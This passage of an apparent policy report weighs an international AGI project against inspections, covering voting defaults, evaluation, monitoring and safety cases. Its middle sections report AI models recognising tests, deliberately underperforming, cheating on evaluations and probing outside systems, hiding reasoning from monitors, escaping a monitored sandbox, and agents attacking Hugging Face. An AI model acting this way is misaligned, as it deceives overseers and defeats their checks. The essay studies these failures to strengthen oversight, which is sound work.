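Under a simple majority rule, the United States gets its way whether training continues or stops by default. Under a two-thirds rule, the default decides both disputes. Even the largest member cannot stop training alone if it continues by default, while a minority with just over a third of the votes can keep it stopped if it stops by default. The default also matters before anyone votes, because a training run that continues during three weeks of negotiation may finish before the negotiation does.

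Under Forethought's draft treaty, development could either continue or stop by default. The treaty requires AI development to follow a "responsible scaling policy" approved by two-thirds of the votes, and this policy could require every large training run to stop until members agreed to continue. But the company doing the training would probably be American, and if it ignored the policy, the United States could protect it by vetoing enforcement.

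Even the two-thirds requirement may restrain the United States less than it seems to. Companies could buy non-voting shares in the project. If they bought all of the 23 per cent on offer and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds. Forethought's main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

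The founders' kill switches would give them another way to stop. The proposal does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone, which would greatly affect the chance of a halt. Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 30 per cent chance of acting on a genuine warning. The chance of a halt is 96 per cent if any one of them can stop the work, but only 10 per cent if five have to act together.

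Needless halts become more likely if any one leader can switch off the data centres. If each founder has a 5 per cent chance of making a needless halt in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one is 37 per cent. Their decisions would not be fully independent, because governments would talk to one another and see much of the same evidence, but making it easier to stop would still mean more needless halts. The project would also need a rule for restarting. If a simple majority could turn the data centres back on, the United States could undo any other founder's halt the next day.

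Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, development would stop by default at four points: before the first stage of training, after that stage, before the project uses the model internally, and before the project gives the model access to more systems or computing power. At each point, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. The board could let them proceed only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers can make watertight safety cases for very advanced models by the time they are able to train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

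A company could adopt this default too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But the company would still be judging its own documents, knowing that a rival might be training in the meantime.

### Money already spent

A project can be hard to stop even when it has no rivals. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they feared Germany, but the work continued after that threat had ended. By the end of 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The project tested its first bomb ten weeks later. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, is the only scientist known to have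 quit because the original reason for the work no longer applied.

The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, and so did the money spent. The project had cost nearly $2 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who then ran war mobilisation and later appointed Acheson's committee, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. The project's leaders could justify the expense most easily by producing a bomb.

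Scientists who opposed using the atomic bomb against Japan had no power to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which was set up in 1945 to advise the President on atomic energy, but they were not full members and the committee did not have to follow their advice. The four supported using the bomb. Other scientists on the bomb project set out their objections in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, but neither changed the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore give technical experts full seats on the AGI project's board, and have Congress give the board legal power to refuse a training run.

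These scientists mostly objected to how their government would use a weapon that worked as intended. Warnings of misalignment should more easily persuade the people in charge, because a misaligned system could harm them too. But such warnings will often be ambiguous, and members who have spent heavily will be inclined to accept the reassuring interpretation.

An international AI project could cost far more than the atomic bomb did. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Members would share the profits, so nearly every government with a say in whether to halt development would lose money by halting it.

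Requiring members to vote for each step would weaken this pressure but could produce deadlock. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would need nearly all of the other founders' 15 per cent, or votes from later members, to reach two-thirds. A group of members could withhold its consent to get more chips or a larger share of the profits, even if it thought the training was safe. Such a deadlock is harmless at first and may even give researchers useful time. But if it lasted for years, members might leave and restart their own programmes, and the race would resume.

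Competition is still the harder problem for a developer that wants to stop, because a company can't remove its rivals by changing its own rules. A company that pauses for six months may lose its place in the industry, while a monopoly that does so gets its benefits six months later. A monopoly can also arrange its finances to make stopping easier. For example, Forethought proposes selling some shares in stages to pay for successive training runs, so members could review the evidence before paying for each one.

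This advantage depends on the ban outside the project holding and on the project stopping by default. If training continues by default and one government has a majority, the project is as likely to stop as that government is, and that government may be racing a country outside the project. An inspection body with the power to halt every laboratory at once would also replace many decisions with one, and it would have no training run of its own to protect. But the laboratories would lobby it to let them continue, and it would need governments willing to enforce its orders against their own companies.

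## Would inspectors have an alignment standard to enforce?

An inspection body with the power to halt every laboratory needs a way to decide when to use that power. An alignment standard would be a test or rule that lets an outsider decide whether a system is aligned well enough. Nuclear inspectors have a comparable standard for bomb material, but accurate measurement alone was not enough to make it work.

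### What a nuclear inspector measures

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the current values, which include 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These amounts allow for material lost during manufacture.

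Inspectors also have a deadline. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they should detect a diversion in about the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA aims for one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, which takes time to extract.

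A nuclear plant's operator keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors check them by weighing and sampling it. The accounts and the measurements never match exactly. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.1 per cent, a loss of 8 kg could look like measurement error, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals. The inspectors' 8 kg threshold is partly a convention too, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.

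Even so, the standard is tied to the danger, because a state with more plutonium can make more bombs. Two laboratories that weigh the same sample will get nearly the same answer, whichever government they work for, and an inspector's presence doesn't change the weight.

Inspectors would have no alignment standard to enforce. A standard would require a property they could measure from outside and a threshold beyond which nobody could rule out a catastrophe, and they have neither. Counting chips doesn't help, because two models of the same size can have quite different aims.

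Inspectors would also need to know how quickly to act, and they may have only hours. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its testing of AI agents. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the state alleges that hundreds of agents escaped containment in July and attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. An inspector who visited monthly would probably have arrived after the attack ended.

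### Models that recognise a test

Inspectors could measure alignment by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and counting how often it does. The result is useful only if the model behaves the same way in real work, and it may not if it can tell a test from real work.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

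Newer models may be much better at recognising tests. ctsd's *KI-Modelle* (2026), a German consultancy's summary of recent AISI findings, states that a current Claude model correctly suspected a test in 96 per cent of cases. The summary appears to name the wrong OpenAI model elsewhere, so the figure needs confirming. Even if correct, the figure would mean little without the rate at which the model suspects a test during ordinary work, since a model that always suspected one would score 100 per cent.

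A made-up example shows how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. Suppose inspectors think a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. An aligned model always passes their test. A misaligned model fails nine times in ten if it mistakes the test for real work, but always passes if it recognises the test.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned |
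|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 96% | 19% |

A pass is strong evidence of alignment in the first row, but it gives inspectors almost no new information in the last. Repeating the test wouldn't help if the model recognised it every time.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor that it might be in a test. Those remarks alone don't show that it would behave differently outside a test. But when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. Part of its good record therefore probably depended on recognising that it was being tested.

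Models can also hide how capable they are. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found in December 2025 that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that any did so spontaneously. A year later, AISI reported that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored.

Testers may not notice when a model misbehaves during a test. AISI built an automated monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, but treats the resulting count as a minimum because the monitor can miss cases. In one evaluation that a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but a quieter attempt might not have been counted.

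### Reading a model's reasoning

Inspectors could also read a model's chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several rival companies and AISI called such monitoring an unusual opportunity for safety.

That opportunity is shrinking. In September 2026, *Astra is hard to monitor* quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". In AISI's report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

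凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the report's figures. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular subjects out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

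In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated computer environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. The result shows that monitors can miss escapes, but it is little evidence of whether the model would try to escape without being told to.

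Part of the decline seems to come from general progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Google and Anthropic accidentally penalised models for what they wrote. A developer that avoids this mistake may still find, even if it isn't rushing, that its next model writes down less of its important reasoning.

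*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI showed customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic's most capable models left the reasoning out by default. A summary could omit the one sentence an inspector needed, so inspectors would also need a legal right to the full text.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal workings, inspectors would come much closer to measuring alignment directly. For years Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards a full account of how models function, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved most of its effort to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

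Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers need monitors that examine internal activity. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and investigators want to know why. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but researchers have made good progress on tools that translate internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

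Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, as Smith and several colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Since two leading teams have given up the more ambitious goal for now, a treaty should not assume that someone will reach it by the time the treaty takes effect. The newer tools could still help inspectors a great deal. If a monitor detects a model planning to deceive someone, inspectors have a reason to stop the work, though the lack of an alert doesn't prove that the model is safe.

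Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, observes that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. A regulator would see fewer incidents in either case, so a decline in incidents would not show that models had become safer. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, say better ways to measure AI safety are urgently needed.

### Rules about process

Since nobody can measure alignment directly, most existing laws regulate how developers work. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November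 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will start in 2028.

The European Union's code of practice, published in 2025, is more detailed. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter agree to assess four risks, including losing control of a model, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators. They must state in advance how much risk they would accept, but they choose that level themselves.

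Process rules reduce misalignment caused by haste because they help auditors find carelessness. An auditor can check whether a company tested a model before using it internally, kept the model's reasoning out of the scoring, and followed its own framework. Such an audit should have caught the larger error that exposed Claude's reasoning to the scoring, and it could find any of Shlegeris's 40 precautions that a company had skipped.

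Audits do much less to prevent misalignment that comes from ignorance. A company can follow every step of its framework and still train a model with the wrong aims, because the framework includes only the steps people have thought of. Confirming that the company followed them therefore tells an auditor little about the model.

SB 53 also allows the developer to rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, but it would have had to publish its reasons.

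Incident reports have a similar weakness. SB 53 covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This sensible definition comes closer to misalignment than anything else in the law. But a company can report only the deception it notices, so a developer with poor monitoring may have less to report than a careful one. The company also has to decide whether the increase in risk was "material".

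### A limit on capability

Regulators could avoid having to judge models' aims by limiting what models can do. A weak system with bad aims can do only limited harm, and people know more about measuring ability than intentions. Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure for such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November.

Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. Developers divide the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

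OpenAI has tracked its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

Developers would agree on a first perplexity limit and promise not to cross it until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a replacement for reading the chain of thought. A perplexity limit can catch progress that a cap on computing power would miss. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the training run falls further below a computing cap, but the model's perplexity is unchanged.

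Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Kaplan also pointed out that loss describes a model only as it stands after pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later and can add a great deal of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, have the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses.

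thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes the same point from OpenAI's data. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much a cap would slow progress. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If that held at the frontier, a cap would make two years of progress take almost four. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

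Kaplan expects them to put that effort into reinforcement learning and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Limiting only pretraining might therefore produce weaker models that behave worse, for example by cheating to get reward.

Companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its scores look lower. For example, suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 900 on the same page. If one company divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, though the second model predicts the page no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters on the page would fix this. But each company also tests on its own private code, so they would need to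 share a test set that none of them had trained on.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to game. Kaplan suggests that outside evaluators and regulators might deter this, which would make a promise between companies subject to a form of inspection.

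Governments would also have to negotiate quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one.

Despite these problems, a capability limit is the closest thing to a significant quantity that anyone has proposed for AI. Inspectors could measure both perplexity and performance on practical tasks, use a secret test set, and count computing power. A developer would then struggle to cheat on every measure at once. Such a limit could also reduce misuse, because a government can do less harm with a weaker system.

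Inspectors can stop developers at the limit, but they also need to know when to let work continue. They would have to use Pachocki's milestone for that, and a milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour is a large part of an alignment standard. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, or will soon find out.

### Making the developer prove it

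Regulators could instead make developers argue, in a safety case, that their systems are acceptably safe. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator must identify the hazards, explain how it controls them, and get the regulator to accept the case before operating.

Safety cases are attractive for AI mainly because doubt counts against the developer. Under an ordinary ban on dangerous systems, an inspector has to show that a model is misaligned, which is close to impossible with present methods. Under a safety case regime, the inspector only has to find a serious gap in the developer's argument that its model is safe. For example, an argument based on the model passing all the developer's tests would be weak if the model could recognise the tests.

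*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the arguments a developer could make that its system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the system from causing one, or that the system would behave well even if it could cause one. It could also rely on the judgement of another AI system, but would then need to show that the other system was trustworthy.

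Frontier developers can no longer rely much on the argument that their systems are too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI itself has rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical. Arguing that controls will contain a system is the most practical approach at present, but the AISI results suggest that this gets harder with each generation. If a system is too capable to contain, its developer would have to argue that its aims are good, which would require the missing measurement of alignment.

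Statistical testing can't easily supply the missing standard. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a single failure. That many tests would be affordable, but a model that passed them all and does a million tasks a day could still misbehave nearly 100 times a day. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

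A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise, even for aircraft, which engineers understand far better than anyone understands frontier AI. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. They had also left many of the hazards they did identify open or unclassified.

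Much therefore depends on who reviews the safety case and how willing they are to reject it. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to challenge one another's safety cases by the time they first use their next models. Rivals would have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they might go easy on one another in the hope of getting the same treatment. If Hastings-Woodhouse is right to doubt that developers can write watertight cases for very advanced models, a strict regulator would reject every such case, which would amount to a halt until researchers found better evidence.

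### Could a standard grow out of inspection?

Supporters of inspection can reply that nuclear inspectors also started work before they had a finished standard. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. It settled on its significant quantities in the 1970s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared plants, and in 1997 the agency introduced a model agreement that gave it more information and wider access.

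AI inspectors could begin with measurements that already exist. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) offers a set of tests and a score for how easily a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators fall together, the earliest broken condition shows where the monitoring first failed.

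A regulator could turn these scores into a rule quite soon. For example, it could forbid a developer to deploy a model that is harder to monitor than its predecessor unless the developer adds a safeguard that compensates. Such a rule would have applied to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI reported that its reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Winter (2026) argues for the underlying principle in *Suspicious Minds*, that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. The rule would preserve the means of detecting a misaligned model, though it would not establish that a model was aligned.

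Inspectors who examined every developer would also learn things no single company could. They could run the same test on all the leading models, see which training methods came before which failures, and run new tests on older models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, treats incident investigation as part of oversight, alongside audits and monitoring. Aviation became safer largely because investigators published the causes of crashes and regulators changed the rules.

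The comparison is only partly encouraging. The physics of plutonium stayed the same while the IAEA improved its methods, but each new generation of AI models can make old tests useless. Aviation regulators could learn from crashes because no crash threatened everyone. AI inspectors can learn from events like the Hugging Face break-in, but they may not get the chance to learn from the failure of a much more capable system.

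A weak standard can also do harm. Once a release depends on a score, the company's staff will look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways won't make the model safer. If a regulator had counted words associated with cheating during Google's accidental penalty, it would have recorded an improvement even though cheating seems to have increased. Inspectors can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret, changing them often, and refusing to describe a pass as proof of safety.

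Time may be the larger problem. Hassabis's standards body would have to vet models with the tests available when it opened, and Constantin quotes Hassabis's view that AGI is "probably only a few short years away". The IAEA took about four decades to reach its present system. Standards can be developed after inspections begin, but if models improve faster than the standards do, inspectors need the power to hold developers back until the standards catch up.

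### The same gap inside an international project

None of this gives international ownership an advantage. An international project would have to decide whether to use each new model it trained, and its scientists would have the same tests as everyone else. The model might also distinguish those tests from ordinary use. If it left more of its reasoning unwritten, the staff would have as much trouble following it as an inspector would.

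Current proposals for ownership depend on a test of whether a system is safe enough, but they do not supply one. MAGIC would expand its systems' abilities only after making them provably safe, and nobody has such a proof for any frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a board vote on safety cases, which gives the decision to different people without giving them better evidence. Forethought's draft treaty calls for extensive testing, but test results can mislead an owner as easily as a regulator.

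Owners would have some practical advantages over inspectors. They could see every training run from the start, read the models' full reasoning, and change a design that was becoming hard to monitor. The consultants of 1946 wanted their proposed authority to choose reactor designs that made diversion easy to detect, and an AI project could similarly refuse to build models whose reasoning is mostly hidden. Inspectors with enough legal power could get the same access and impose the same restriction, though they would probably learn of problems later and have to argue with each company's lawyers.

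The project would also have to judge its own work. If a company and an inspector disagree about ambiguous results, the company at least has to answer someone who did not build the model. In an international project, the scientists who trained the model and the governments that paid for it would have to decide whether 30,000 clean tests meant that the model was aligned or that it had recognised it was being tested.

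## How much outside scrutiny and variety of research would survive?

Because nobody can measure alignment directly, safety depends heavily on someone noticing a developer's mistakes. International ownership would put most of the people who could notice them in one organisation. An inspection regime would leave those people in separate companies, which have reasons to criticise one another but see little of one another's work.

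### The case for pooling experts

Brundage compares AI development today to a world where laws or distrust stop builders from working together, so each building has only one builder. The best safety engineer helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable system. Companies also keep secrets to protect their lead, and their published advances often surprise competitors, so each company probably knows things that would help the others.

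Suppose one expert in 200 would spot a particular flaw in a training method, and five companies each employ 100 experts. The chance that somebody at a given company spots the flaw is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. If all 500 experts worked on one system, the chance would be 92 per cent.

The higher figure assumes that all 500 can see the method, judge it independently and speak freely. Brundage's security measures might prevent that. He suggests experimenting with dividing the project's technical secrets among groups of staff, to limit what one leaker could reveal. If only 100 people could see each method, the chance would fall back to 39 per cent. Brundage accepts that too much division could also make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

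Five separate companies could get the same benefit if each let the others' experts attack its models to find weaknesses. Brundage wants them to start this "mutual red teaming" before they combine their most advanced work. He expects it to encourage a merger, because some designs and teams would stand up to criticism better than others. But once the companies merged, their experts would no longer gain commercially from finding faults in one another's work.

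### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Both relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for the Claude models. They were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off.

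In one test, the developer had told Opus 4 to keep a password secret. The model identified the user's request as a trick and wrote that it would not comply, but revealed the password anyway.

Anthropic's tests covered misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most reliably. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more readily with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

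OpenAI learned fairly little new about its models' faults. It had already found similar results for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's criticisms mostly concerned problems OpenAI was already working on. It did value Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, including some about whistleblowing. The comparisons between the companies were also rough. In one set of tests, OpenAI reused prompts that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

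Even so, a single project could not repeat the exercise, because no other company would have frontier models, its own tests and a commercial reason to find faults. Independent evaluators could do some of this work, and OpenAI thought they would be particularly useful for standardising the testing tools.

The exercise also shows how little rivals may agree to reveal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement early in 2026 to test each other's models. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. A tester could therefore have found a fault only after the public was using the model.

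The companies abandoned even this limited deal, for unknown reasons. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests several obstacles. Testing would show a competitor where a model fails, and the competitor could train a cheaper model on the answers it collected. If a company released a model after a rival had warned it in writing, victims of an accident could use the warning in court. A company could avoid creating that evidence by refusing to take part.

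Competition law may be less of a problem. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reports that in September an OpenAI executive said the company needed no antitrust exemption to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. But Brundage suspects that parts of his plan would need special permission.

An inspection regime could extend such tests to unreleased models and make them compulsory for every developer, so that none would gain by staying out. Inspectors would still need to watch the testers. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could approve each other's models in a way that kept out smaller competitors without improving safety.

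### Secrecy and dissent inside a monopoly

Forethought objects that a single Western project would leave fewer people with both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. This objection applies to an exclusive international project too. Forethought suggests requiring the project to be open about its systems' abilities and its own risk analyses, and perhaps forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But the project might be able to ignore these rules once it became powerful enough.

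Classification could make the problem worse by keeping information from the project's own staff. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos during the war, recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and found workers moving uranium dissolved in water and planning to handle enriched uranium the same way. The army had not told most of the workers what the uranium was for. Others in the project knew that water slows neutrons, so that much less uranium can start a chain reaction, but secrecy had kept this from the workers. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger, and the plant's engineers changed their designs.

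Staff who see a problem also need to be able to say so without losing their careers. Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the government included that opposition in its charges when it moved to withdraw his security clearance in December 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the withdrawal in 1954, on other grounds. Without a clearance, he could no longer advise on nuclear weapons. An AI researcher who falls out with one company can usually move to another, but an exclusive project would be the only employer at the frontier.

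Whistleblower laws might also not cover an international project. CERN and the IAEA are largely immune from national courts, and their staff take employment disputes to a tribunal run by the International Labour Organization. A researcher in California at an AI project with similar immunity might be unable to use the state's protections for AI company employees, so the founding treaty would have to include its own protections.

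### The economics of parallel research

A merger could also leave everyone working on the same idea. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson explained when a sponsor should pay for several approaches at once. Early estimates of what a new technology will cost are often badly wrong. If a sponsor can learn much more by spending a little on each design, it may save money by starting several and dropping all but the best.

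For example, suppose a government is choosing among designs that it expects to cost $10 billion each. The true costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $2 billion. Spending the first $0.5 billion on a design reveals its true cost. The government then finishes the cheapest design and loses $0.5 billion on each of the others.

| Designs started | Expected cost of the cheapest | Lost on the others | Expected total |
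|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 billion | $0 | $10.00 billion |
| 2 | $8.87 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.37 billion |
| 3 | $8.31 billion | $1.0 billion | $9.31 billion |
| 4 | $7.94 billion | $1.5 billion | $9.44 billion |
| 5 | $7.67 billion | $2.0 billion | $9.67 billion |

Starting three designs is cheapest, but starting five would be cheapest if the standard deviation were twice as large. Parallel research therefore makes the most sense when people know least about which approach will work, as long as the early stages are cheap.

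The Manhattan Project followed this logic, though with expensive later stages. In 1942 its leaders could not tell which method would produce enough material for a bomb, so they pursued several. They soon dropped centrifuges but built three plants at Oak Ridge to enrich uranium. One used magnets, another pumped gas through fine barriers, and a third, added in 1944, heated a liquid uranium compound. They also built reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, to make plutonium. No uranium plant did all the enrichment in time, so in 1945 the project passed uranium from the heating plant to the gas plant and then to the magnet plant, which raised it to bomb grade.

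These four routes cost about $1.4 billion, nearly three-quarters of the project's total. The army closed the heating plant soon after Japan surrendered, and the gas plant had made most of the magnets unnecessary by the end of 1946.

Variety in research also saved the plutonium bomb. Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from the reactors would start reacting too early for this to work. But a small group had been studying implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, since 1943. The laboratory reorganised around that idea and tested an implosion bomb a year later.

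Alignment research meets Nelson's first condition, since experts disagree widely about which methods will work. It may not meet the others. Researchers can test many methods cheaply on small models, but a method that works on them may fail at the frontier, where training is extremely expensive. Brundage concedes that his project could scale up only one or a few systems. The sponsor also has to recognise the best approach, and nobody has a standard for judging alignment. If a project trained five models and kept the one with the best test results, it might choose the one best at recognising when it is being tested.

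Separate companies don't guarantee variety either. They hire from the same pool of researchers and compete for the same customers, so they have reason to copy whatever works. A monopoly could spend ten years developing the safer designs that Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lose in an open market, but it could also cancel every alternative with a single budget decision.

### A second weapons laboratory

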